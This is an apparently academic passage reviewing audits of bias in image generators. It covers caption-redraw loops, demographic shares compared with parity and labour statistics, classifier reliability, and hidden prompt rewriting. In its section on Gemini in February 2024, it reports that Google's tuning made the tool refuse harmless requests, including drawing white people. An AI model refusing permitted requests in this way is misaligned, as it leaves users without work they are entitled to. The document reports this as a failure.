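An earlier experiment has the same gap. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, took 150 prompts that people had written for image generators and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash draw a picture for each. Gemini then described the picture, and the same generator drew a new one from the description. They compared the pairs with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look to a trained network, and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions. By their thresholds, 99.3% of the pairs differed substantially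 on LPIPS and 91.5% on SSIM. (These percentages don't fit 150 pairs but do fit 141, so a few pairs may be missing.)

The numbers may exaggerate what the descriptions lose, because even two pictures drawn from the same prompt differ. SSIM is especially strict, since it gives a low score when a rabbit moves from the left of the picture to the right, even if every detail of the rabbit is correct. Kodathala and Vunnam left out measures of overall meaning because they thought these could hide the loss of fine detail.

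Drawing two pictures from each description would help both studies. Let $x$ be the original, let $y$ and $y'$ be two pictures drawn from its description, and let $D$ be any measure of how much two pictures differ. An auditor could then compare the averages of

$$D(x,y)\quad\text{and}\quad D(y,y').$$

If $D(x,y)$ and $D(y,y')$ are about equal, the original looks like one more picture of the same description, with no sign of a consistent distortion. A large $D(y,y')$ would still show that the pictures vary a lot, because the description leaves much open or because the generator ignores parts of it. If $D(x,y)$ is clearly larger than $D(y,y')$, the description or the generator is shifting the pictures in some direction. Kodathala and Vunnam's design suits this test well because the same generator drew their originals and reconstructions.

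The generator's part is clearer in a study of people. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA describe the activity or emotion of people in photographs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw new pictures from the text. They told LLaVA to ignore other aspects. In one collection of faces labelled as happy, the share of women rose from 59% in the photographs to 92% in the new pictures, and the share of Asian people fell from 16% to under 1%. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so most of the shift probably comes from the generator's defaults.

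Not every shift followed a stereotype. The share of women in pictures of sports roughly doubled, from 9% to 20%. The exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because LLaVA labelled the people in the new pictures, while human annotators appear to have labelled those in the originals. Running LLaVA on the original photographs too would show how much of the change comes from this difference in labelling, though the difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 59% to 92%.

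### Repeating the loop

Small losses can add up when a model describes the redrawn picture, a generator draws a new one from that description, and the cycle repeats. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 such chains for 100 rounds each, using LLaVA and Stable Diffusion XL. They started from 100 deliberately varied prompts and ran each at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's wording.

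One chain began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. It turned into people reading in a library, then a luxurious room, and finally a luxurious room with red decor. Across all the chains, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". An earlier study, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also found that repeated rounds lead away from the first image.

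The figure of 12 groups is only a rough summary. The grouping method divides any collection into groups, and it found 14 to 20 when Hintze and colleagues analysed each level of randomness separately. The instructions probably also encouraged grand scenes, since they asked for "vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words. The Gothic cathedrals and palaces suggest a European leaning, but the study didn't measure culture.

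Hintze and colleagues tested whether the describer or the generator has more effect on drift, which they measured as the change in meaning from one description to the next. They combined four describers with four generators and ran 40 chains for each combination. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in drift, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%.

This suggests that choosing a better describer would help more than choosing a better generator, but it doesn't show that descriptions cause most of the loss. If all four generators lost the same details, the choice of generator would explain none of the variation. The measure also favours this result because it uses only the text, so a describer that varies its wording from round to round adds to the drift even if the pictures stay the same. About 85% of the variation remained unexplained.

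Simple content can disappear as well. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, played this "telephone game" with GPT-4o as the describer and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. After five rounds, a single everyday thing had vanished or turned into something else in 26.4% of the games. They then tested 400 pairs of things placed side by side, with three games of five rounds for each pair, and computed

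$$F=\frac{\text{rounds in which both things appear}}{15}.$$

$F$ was below 1 for 246 of the 400 pairs, but a single miss in 15 rounds is enough for that, so the result doesn't mean that most pairs were usually lost. The more informative result is that scores for OpenAI's system correlated at about 0.5 with those for two Chinese companies' systems. Some combinations are evidently fragile in all three. These could include objects that mix two artistic traditions, but Zhao and colleagues tested only ordinary objects.

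### The language of the description

All the descriptions in *Polytropos* are in English, and a different language might have preserved different details. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared English and Japanese captions of the same images. The English captions focused more on the main object and the Japanese ones more on the whole scene. GPT-4o's captions showed similar shifts when only the output language changed. Three native Japanese speakers read 200 of its Japanese captions and also found that the captions tended to describe the scene as a whole.

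Grammar probably accounts for part of this difference. The researchers took English captions that professionals had translated into Japanese and machine-translated them back into English. The results scored as more focused on the whole scene than the originals, although the content should have been the same. A measured difference in focus may therefore reflect the order in which a caption mentions things rather than a missing detail. Redrawing the captions could help tell these apart, because a background object mentioned late can still appear in the picture, while one the caption omits usually won't.

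*Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) argues that existing image collections and models may already contain different information about a picture depending on the language. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from a description. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) points out that the common goal of describing the same thing in the same way in every language conflicts with another common goal, adapting to the reader's culture.

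One object Jiang and colleagues discuss is a Japanese votive painting from 1649 that shows a lion under a peony tree with writing around it. An English description may need to explain that people hung such paintings at shrines, but many Japanese readers would already know this. A Japanese description without the explanation has an omission if the standard is equal treatment, but is well adapted to its readers if the standard is cultural awareness. Leaving out the writing is a fault under both standards, because everyone can see it.

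## Workers drawn from neutral prompts: comparing image generators with the census

The standard audit of image generators looks at how they draw people at work when the prompt gives no gender or race:

1. The auditor writes a prompt that names a job and nothing else about the person, such as "a photo of a teacher".
2. The generator draws many pictures from it.
3. A classifier labels the perceived gender or race of the person in each picture.
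4. The auditor compares the shares with a reference distribution, usually parity (an even split) or a country's labour statistics.

An audit's conclusion often depends on which reference distribution it uses, because the same images can be far from parity but close to the labour statistics, or the reverse.

In an early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion draw 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared the results with US labour figures for 2021. Their classifier labelled 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. It labelled every generated housekeeper and nurse as a woman. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. The model drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white, although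 in the United States cooks are more likely than chefs to be white.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues extended this work to about 150 occupations and several generators, and again found that the images showed mostly men and white people. Gupta and Brown then asked whether newer models do better in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026).

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown chose ten jobs that men have historically dominated in the United States and ten that women have. They wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each job, and four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, each generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace, an open-source face classifier, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in the historically female jobs, it labelled 57.6% as men, although men make up about 19% of the US workforce in those jobs on average.

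The newer versions did not improve steadily. The table gives two averages over the 20 jobs, in percentage points. One is how far the share of men was from 50%. The other is the share of women in the pictures minus their share of the US workforce.

| Version | Men in pictures | Distance from parity | Gap from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
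| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |

From the oldest version to the newest, SD 3 Medium, the average distance from parity hardly changed, but the average gap from the workforce shrank by about a quarter. This difference comes mostly from how the two averages are calculated, so it is little evidence that SD 3 Medium has moved towards the real workforce. The gap from the workforce keeps the sign of each error, so too many men in one job and too many women in another cancel out. Both raise the distance from parity, which ignores direction.

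This makes both averages poor measures of their own standards. Women make up almost exactly 50% of the workforce in these 20 jobs on average, so a generator that drew women half the time in every job would have an average workforce gap of about zero, despite being roughly 31 points off in a typical job. A generator that matched the workforce perfectly would be 31 points from parity on average, a worse score than SD 3 Medium's. Averaging the size of each job's workforce gap, regardless of sign, would avoid the first problem.

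The improvement was limited to the historically female jobs, where the average shortfall of women fell from 41 points in SD 1.5 to 26 in SD 3 Medium. In the historically male jobs, it rose from about 13 points to 15. The share of people labelled white also rose, from 56.7% to 62.0%, but Gupta and Brown did not compare race with workforce figures.

Gupta and Brown call SDXL's result a "deployment gap" because many people still use this version even though its output is more skewed than that of its predecessor or successor. The skew may be partly an artefact of image size. They ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels, but SDXL was designed for 1,024 by 1,024, so these pictures may not be typical of what its users get. In a small side test, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew men in 16 of 20 pictures of programmers, while the Stable Diffusion versions drew between 97% and 100% men.

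### Parity or the workforce

Individual jobs show how much depends on the reference distribution. These results are all from Gupta and Brown.

| Job and version | Women in pictures | Women in US workforce | Points from parity | Points from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker, SD 2.1 | 0% | 4% | 50 | 4 |
| Pilot, SD 3 Medium | 2% | 9% | 48 | 7 |
| Programmer, SD 3 Medium | 0% | 22% | 50 | 22 |
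| Nurse, SD 1.5 | 65% | 87% | 15 | 22 |
| Teacher, SD 2.1 | 17% | 74% | 33 | 57 |
| Hair stylist, SDXL | 31% | 92% | 19 | 61 |

Measured against parity, the pictures of pilots are much worse than those of hair stylists. Measured against the workforce, they are much better.

The case for parity is that someone who types "a pilot" hasn't asked for a man, and past hiring is a weak reason to supply one. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) points out that labour statistics may contain the bias that equality programmes are trying to remove. Matching those statistics also does little for people who generate only a few pictures. If 9% of a generator's pilots are women, as in the US workforce, a user who asks for ten pictures has a 39% chance of seeing no women.

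Parity works less well for race, because the target depends on how many categories the auditor uses. With four categories, each group should get 25% of the pictures, but splitting one category in two lowers the target to 20% for every group.

Supporters of workforce figures can reply that pictures of a job also shape what viewers believe about who does it. If half of all generated construction workers were women, viewers wouldn't learn that the trade employs very few. For preschool teachers, 95% of whom are women in the United States, parity would mean replacing nearly half the women with men. Comparing images with workforce figures also shows whether a model exaggerates an existing imbalance, which a comparison with parity can't show.

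An auditor has to choose which country's workforce to compare the images with. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish statistics and found that the generator Ideogram came close to them. Women appeared in 98% of its pictures of jobs that are over 90% female and in 48% of its pictures of balanced jobs. For DALL·E 3, the figures were 47% and 3%. In another country, some of these jobs would be grouped differently because the share of women in them would be different.

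Job titles can be hard to match to labour statistics even within one country. About 29% of American janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with about 89% of maids and housekeepers, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner". Their figure of 48% for "scientist" combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%). Labour statistics also record how people identify, while the classifier labels how a drawn person looks, so the two can differ even when the pictures are perfectly realistic.

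Smith and colleagues found in their survey that most audits adopt parity or workforce figures as the reference distribution without defending the choice, and rarely state how close a model's output must come to that reference. They think an audit needs such a threshold to declare a model fair, but not to describe or compare models. They also warn that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve a group badly. Naik and Nushi came close to using a threshold in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), when they counted how many of 43 occupations had a share of women within five percentage points of the US figure. DALL-E 2 was within that range for eight occupations and Stable Diffusion for seven.

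There is no single agreed standard, so the most convincing evidence of bias comes from results that fall outside the range between parity and the workforce share. Women make up 17% of the teachers in SD 2.1's images, which is below parity and even further below their share of the workforce. They make up 2% of the pilots, which is also outside the range, but only seven points below their 9% share of the workforce. For nurses, the figure is 65%, which lies between parity and the workforce share, so whether it counts as bias depends on which standard is used.

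This test changes how to interpret a larger comparison of commercial models. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) had 13 generators draw one picture for each of 75 professions.

| Professions | Men in pictures | Men in US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Not stereotyped | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

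In Contreras's study, the pictures of male professions are more one-sided than the workforce, while those of female professions are slightly less one-sided. Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, but a simpler description is that they draw too many men in every category, as Gupta and Brown's results also suggest. The share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. These results call for some caution because Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing software, and used language models to look up the labour figures.

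### Audits without labour statistics

An auditor can avoid choosing a workforce by not naming a job in the prompt. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that users might think interchangeable, and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. The table shows the share that DeepFace labelled as women.

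| Prompt (followed by "photorealistic") | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

This tests whom the models draw by default, so it doesn't show how they draw workers. The reference distribution is also less contentious here, since about half of all people are women. One model draws far more women than that, and the other far fewer. Pooling their pictures would have hidden this, because women make up 61.5% of all 3,200, which looks like a mild skew. Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias, but has no evidence from inside either company.

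Another approach is to compare two prompts. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, varied how prompts for 210 occupations described income and collected more than 2,500 portraits from three generators. Prompts that mentioned a high income consistently produced portraits of people with lighter skin, and adding constraints to the prompts reduced this effect only modestly. The shift was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than for xAI's Grok-2 Image.

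These prompts work like counterfactual pairs. If the prompts differ only in income and skin tone changes with it, the generator has linked the two, whatever the real workforce looks like. Maurya and colleagues also say that the models amplify stereotypes. That claim requires a reference distribution showing how skin tone varies with income among real people.

### Jobs, places and surnames

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, designed an audit that American public bodies, such as school districts, could use when buying AI tools. They start from the legal risks of requiring a supplier to meet racial targets. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing, which means adjusting racial shares to mirror the surrounding community, "patently unconstitutional", so a school district that set such targets might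 be acting unconstitutionally. It might also violate the supplier's freedom of speech by forcing the company to express a message.

American courts accept indirect evidence of discrimination, which can include bias against "ethnic" names in employment cases or a lender's refusal to give mortgages in certain neighbourhoods in housing cases. Mucher and colleagues therefore use prompts that don't mention race but contain a *proxy*, a fact that correlates with it. Each prompt gives a person's job, last name or where they are from, and asks for a picture in the style of a standard ID photo. They then report how the pictures compare with US census data and leave the institution to decide what is fair. They liken this to the factual disclosures about algorithms that a court in Texas declined to block in 2025.

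The legal reasoning is plausible, but the proxies matter less than the method's name suggests, because the auditor still has a model classify every picture by race. If anything makes this acceptable, it is the separate argument that US law treats classifying people to investigate discrimination differently from classifying them to distribute benefits. Occupation audits have also used race-neutral prompts since the study by Bianchi and colleagues.

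Places and surnames are more useful additions to a prompt because they narrow down which figures to compare the images with. The obvious reference distribution for "a person from Baltimore" is the population of Baltimore, whereas "a lawyer" could live anywhere. Whether a generator should match the census remains an open question.

Mucher and colleagues used 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames in their prompts, and three generators each drew 100 pictures per prompt. They compared the racial makeup of the pictures with the census using the total variation distance (TVD). Hirota and colleagues used the same measure for stories, but they compared each racial group's share with an equal share and rescaled the result to 100. A TVD of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 pictures would need a different racial label to match the census.

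| Generator | Places | Jobs | Surnames | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

Chance explains little of this, since a generator that sampled people exactly in proportion to the US population would score about 0.06 with 100 pictures. However, the averages depend on the list of prompts, because Mucher and colleagues picked jobs, places and surnames in which one racial group or another is especially common.

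TVD doesn't show which groups are missing, so the breakdown by race is more informative. If 69% of the people in a job are white, a generator that draws only white people scores 0.31. All three generators drew too few Black people. Google's Imagen did worst, with 172 pictures labelled Black out of 15,000, and it underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. It drew mostly white people for Baltimore. Surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave accurate results in all three generators, but Charles, a surname common among Black Americans, did not.

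Stable Diffusion's images differ most from the census, partly because they show many Asian people, including as CEOs and actors. Mucher and colleagues note that the images are closer to the world's population than to that of the United States. An auditor in another country might therefore rate the model better. Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest ones on average.

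Images with varied skin tones can still show similar faces. Of the three generators, Stable Diffusion produced the most similar faces, and it drew nearly the same face for a person from Oakland and a person from Queens. In all three, pictures of Black people resembled one another more than pictures within other groups did. A count of racial labels would not detect this, because a model could match the census exactly while drawing the same Black face repeatedly.

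Mucher and colleagues do not say which standard is correct. They ask whether a model should reproduce the fact that about 5% of American lawyers are Black or present a more equal future. They expect some school districts to want local accuracy and others to want more pictures of under-represented groups. This position is reasonable for people building a measuring tool, although they still use the US census as the target for their headline TVD.

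### Bias in videos

Auditors have begun to apply similar methods to video. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, generated 30 five-second videos for each of 17 occupations with the original version of OpenAI's Sora. They measured how strongly each occupation's videos were associated with women or men, rather than counting the women and men in them. They used CLIP's image encoder to turn 20 frames of each video into vectors, and averaged the vectors. They then calculated how much closer the videos of nurses, for example, were to videos of women than to videos of men, and divided the difference by its standard deviation.

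These scores closely followed US labour statistics for 2024, with correlations of 0.93 for gender and 0.83 for race. Correlations this high mean that Sora's scores put the jobs in roughly the right order, but the scores could still be far off for every job. In Naik and Nushi's test, DALL-E 2's share of women had a correlation of 0.84 with the US figures but was within five percentage points of them for only eight of 43 jobs.

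The scores can also understate an obvious skew. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for doctors, engineers and software developers, but the scores showed only a small to medium association with men. Sun and colleagues attribute this to work clothes, which also affect the vectors. When they added an instruction to the prompts to avoid bias, the jobs associated with men became more balanced, but nurses and elementary school teachers moved further towards women.

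Evidence on newer video models is limited. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found stereotypes in the images, dialogue and sound of videos from Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1, but tested only three situations.

### How reliable the labels are

The classifiers in these audits work differently. DeepFace is a network trained mainly on real photographs. Bianchi and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, then gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. Mucher and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the person's apparent race.

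Bianchi and colleagues' method has two weaknesses. It uses only three racial categories (white, Black and Asian), so it has to place every Latino person in one of them. It also labels images with CLIP, which Stable Diffusion uses too, so the image generation and the labelling may share associations.

Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels against those one of them gave to 50 pictures, and 48 matched. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. They also set DeepFace to return a label even when it finds no face, which could matter for pictures of a firefighter in a mask or a builder seen from behind.

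None of this threatens the large gaps, but it does matter in very one-sided jobs. If the classifier mislabels a fraction $e$ of both men and women, a true share $w$ of women appears as

$$w(1-e)+(1-w)e.$$

With $e=0.04$, a generator that drew only men as construction workers would appear to draw 4% women, exactly matching the US workforce. The same value of $e$ would lower the share of women among SD 2.1's teachers from the measured 17% to about 14%, which changes little.

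Race is harder to label. Two members of Mucher's team labelled 300 pictures and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79, while Gemini agreed with them at 0.72 on average. Agreement on the Hispanic category was much lower, at 0.46, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for people whom the human labellers considered white. This error overcounts Hispanic people and undercounts white people, so Stable Diffusion's shortage of Hispanic people and Imagen's surplus of white people are probably real. Imagen's surplus of Hispanic people in the prompts about places could be due to the classifier.

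Some auditors prefer to measure skin tone because software can do so without racial categories. Balestrio's program finds the face, removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and groups the remaining pixels by colour. It then matches the dominant colour to standard scales, such as the Monk scale, which has ten tones. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was designed to describe how skin reacts to the sun, so it distinguishes poorly among darker tones.

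The measured colour also depends on lighting and make-up. Balestrio corrects for lighting by using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. The women still came out darker than the men, which he attributes at least partly to the blush and warm make-up that the generators often gave the women. The same problem could affect any study that compares skin tone between groups who are made up or lit differently.

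Skin tone and race labels can also disagree. DeepFace labelled more than 96% of Balestrio's pictures as white, but Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, about the middle, and 71% of them were Fitzpatrick type III or darker. Make-up may explain some of the disagreement, or DeepFace may have labelled people with medium skin tones as white. Balestrio reports no human check of the labels, which makes the 96% figure less certain, but both measures clearly show an almost complete absence of dark skin.

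### How much the wording matters

GPT Image 1.5 drew 0.8% women for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone", which suggests that an audit with a single prompt can be badly misleading. The wording of prompts about jobs matters too. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work".

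Gupta and Brown report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to wording. Their index, the standard deviation of the share of men across the five prompts, rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. But each prompt had only 20 pictures, so the index can be high even when the wording has no effect. If a model had a 50% chance of drawing a man whatever the prompt, the index would be about 11 points by chance alone, and if it had a 95% chance, about 5. This could explain why the index was higher for historically female jobs, where the shares were closer to 50%. It could also explain part of the increase in SD 3 Medium, which drew a more even mix in those jobs.

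Other evidence suggests that many defaults persist when the wording changes. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four open models to generate 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity. The background and camera framing changed with the setting, but gender cues, typical clothes and tools mostly remained. Three of the four models drew only female dancers in every setting.

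These results are compatible if wording matters most where a model has no strong default. The training data has a fairly even balance of male and female attorneys, and the prompt can shift the images toward either. Programmers were at least 97% male in all four versions of Stable Diffusion, averaged over five prompts, so wording could have had little effect.

### Whether the model exaggerates its training data

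Bias amplification can be measured against the workforce or against the training data. Smith and colleagues cite as amplification a drop from 25% women among the engineers in the training pictures to about 10% in the generated ones. These figures come from Seshadri and colleagues, who used them to argue that the comparison is misleading.

They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, and used CLIP to label gender in these and in the training pictures. If $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated pictures for an occupation and $T$ the percentage among the training pictures, amplification is

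$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

For engineers this is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Unlike auditors' prompts, captions often mention gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" gives no gender, so it resembles only the captions that also omit it. Among engineers in training pictures with such captions, about 10% were women, the same as in the generated pictures.

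Seshadri and colleagues then made the captions in the comparison more like the prompts.

| Training captions used | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced the figure to 0.68, but that is misleadingly low because many of these captions state the gender and the model generated the gender stated. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05.

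The mismatch explains much of the amplification but not all of it. With the prompt "a portrait photo of", 8.72 points of amplification remained after both restrictions. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded every occupation where the training pictures leaned towards one gender and the generated pictures towards the other, so the formula was never applied to such reversals. Girrbach and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion draws mostly men for many words whose training pictures show mostly women.

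The argument matters most to developers, because if short prompts make the model draw on the most stereotyped part of its training data, rewriting the captions may help more than changing how the model learns. The argument doesn't affect comparisons with the workforce, since users often type short prompts and the pictures they get are just as skewed whichever explanation is right.

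## Prompts rewritten before the image is drawn

Users often type short prompts, and in many products a language model rewrites them before the image is generated, usually making them longer and more specific. The picture then reflects instructions that the user didn't write and may never see.

Companies rewrite prompts partly to get better pictures and partly to influence who appears in them. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for developers who used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud, gives the aim as "more diverse and higher-quality images". In its example, a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline becomes a paragraph describing a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The rewriting also steers requests away from violence, public figures and trademarked characters. Developers couldn't turn it off, and the language model could rewrite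 the same request differently each time. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, but OpenAI also rewrites prompts for its newer generators.

### From request to picture

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, gives an example from DALL-E 3:

1. *Request.* The user asks for an image of a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal in their home.
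2. *Rewritten prompt.* The language model asks for a Middle Eastern couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and preparing a traditional Saudi dish. It adds geometric patterns, wooden cabinets and fond smiles.
3. *Picture.* The generator draws from the rewritten prompt. If the couple in the picture wear robes, the generator has followed its instructions, although the user never mentioned clothes.

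An auditor who has only the request and the picture can't tell which component is responsible for the robes, because the generator might have drawn them anyway. If $r$ stands for a possible rewritten prompt, then

$$p(\text{image}\mid\text{request})=\sum_r p(r\mid\text{request})\;p(\text{image}\mid r).$$

An audit of final images estimates only the left side. Very different combinations of rewriter and generator can produce the same value, as with these two invented products:

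| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts that ask for traditional dress | 80% | 0% |
| Pictures with traditional dress when the prompt asks for it | 70% | 70% |
| Pictures with traditional dress when it doesn't | 20% | 60% |
| All pictures with traditional dress | 60% | 60% |

Stopping the rewriter from mentioning clothes would lower product A's figure to 20% but would not change product B's. Product B needs a different generator or different training data.

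### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app. Users soon shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

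The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning hadn't made an exception for prompts that specify who should appear, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting, where users should get exactly what they ask for. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

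An image of a Black Nazi soldier is a distortion, because the historical setting in the prompt makes a range of ethnicities wrong, while a refusal to draw a white couple is an omission. Raghavan attributes the refusal to excessive caution about sensitive prompts, not to the attempt to show a range. This is a company's account of its own failure, and it includes no data.

Raghavan also never mentions prompt rewriting. "Tuning" could mean further training, hidden instructions or both, and the pictures alone don't show which. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a blanket correction can override a user's request, but weak evidence about rewriting in particular.

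Google immediately switched off images of people. Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before they were switched back on, but didn't say how the tuning would change. Google's later models draw people again, but one of them drew mostly women for Balestrio's neutral prompts, so its default gender balance is still far from even.

### What OpenAI shows developers

OpenAI tells developers that when they request a picture through one of its main language models, that model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". In the documentation's example, a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf" becomes a prompt in which the otter wears the scarf and both animals are "cute and friendly". The request left these details open, and adding them does little harm here, but the same process can fill in a person's age or clothes.

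The software returns the revised prompt with the picture, so a developer can compare it with the request but can't see the instructions behind the rewriting. If a revised prompt mentions traditional dress, the developer can't tell whether OpenAI instructed the language model to add cultural detail or the model added it without such an instruction. Alsudais found the revised prompts through the developer interface and was unsure whether the ordinary chat interface would show them.

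Developers can also call the image model directly, which OpenAI recommends for a single picture from one prompt. But the response format for direct requests also has a field for a revised prompt, so the prompt may still be rewritten. Alsudais could not get any revised prompts for Google's model.

### "Traditional" dress for 206 nationalities

Alsudais studied how often generators put people in traditional dress when the prompt names only a nationality and an everyday activity. DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each drew one picture for every combination of 206 nationalities and five activities (cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop), for a total of 2,060 pictures. The list originally had 209 countries, but OpenAI's system blocked requests for South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar.

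Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the pictures overall, 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa, and 65.0% of those for South Asia. Alsudais counted a picture even if only one person in it, such as a spectator at a football match, wore traditional dress. Alsudais also had no figures on what people in each country wear, and robes in a café are ordinary in some countries.

The result for sport is harder to excuse. In 15.9% of the football and jogging pictures, someone taking part wore clothes unsuited to the activity, though this count also includes suits.

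For DALL-E 3, Alsudais could compare the pictures with the revised prompts. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures showing traditional dress and in 16.6% of those for other pictures. These figures imply that about 58% of the pictures whose revised prompt contained the word showed traditional dress, compared with about 21% of the rest.

Some of this difference comes from the mix of activities. The rewriter used "traditional" in 88% of the cooking prompts, perhaps often to describe the food, but in only 1% of the working-from-home prompts. Cooking pictures also showed the most traditional dress. If the word had no connection with clothes within any activity, and DALL-E 3's pictures of traditional dress were spread across activities in the same proportions as for the two models combined, the figures would still be about 39% and 22%. By this rough calculation,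 the mix of activities accounts for half of the gap.

The rewriter probably contributes to the pattern, but this word can't fully explain it, since half of DALL-E 3's pictures with traditional dress came from revised prompts without the word. A direct test would be to delete the word from the revised prompts and generate the pictures again. This wasn't possible with DALL-E 3, because its software would have rewritten the edited prompts too.

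The rewriter added "diverse" more often than any other word. It also inserted labels such as "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". The rewriting was meant to vary the people in the pictures, but it also added traditional kitchens and clothes to the prompts.

### Scores that favour the costume

Image-text scores may not help auditors catch unrequested costumes, because the scores can favor pictures that contain them. Alsudais tested three scorers: CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, which was told to rate how well the picture matched the text. When the prompt named a country, all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress. GPT-4.1 mini gave those pictures an average of 80.0 and pictures without it 74.4.

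Alsudais then scored the same pictures against short descriptions with and without the country, such as "A group of people from [country] jogging" and "A group of people jogging". The table gives the difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g=\frac{\bar s_{\text{traditional}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

A positive number means that the scorer favoured traditional dress.

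| Scorer | Country named | Country removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 0.22 |
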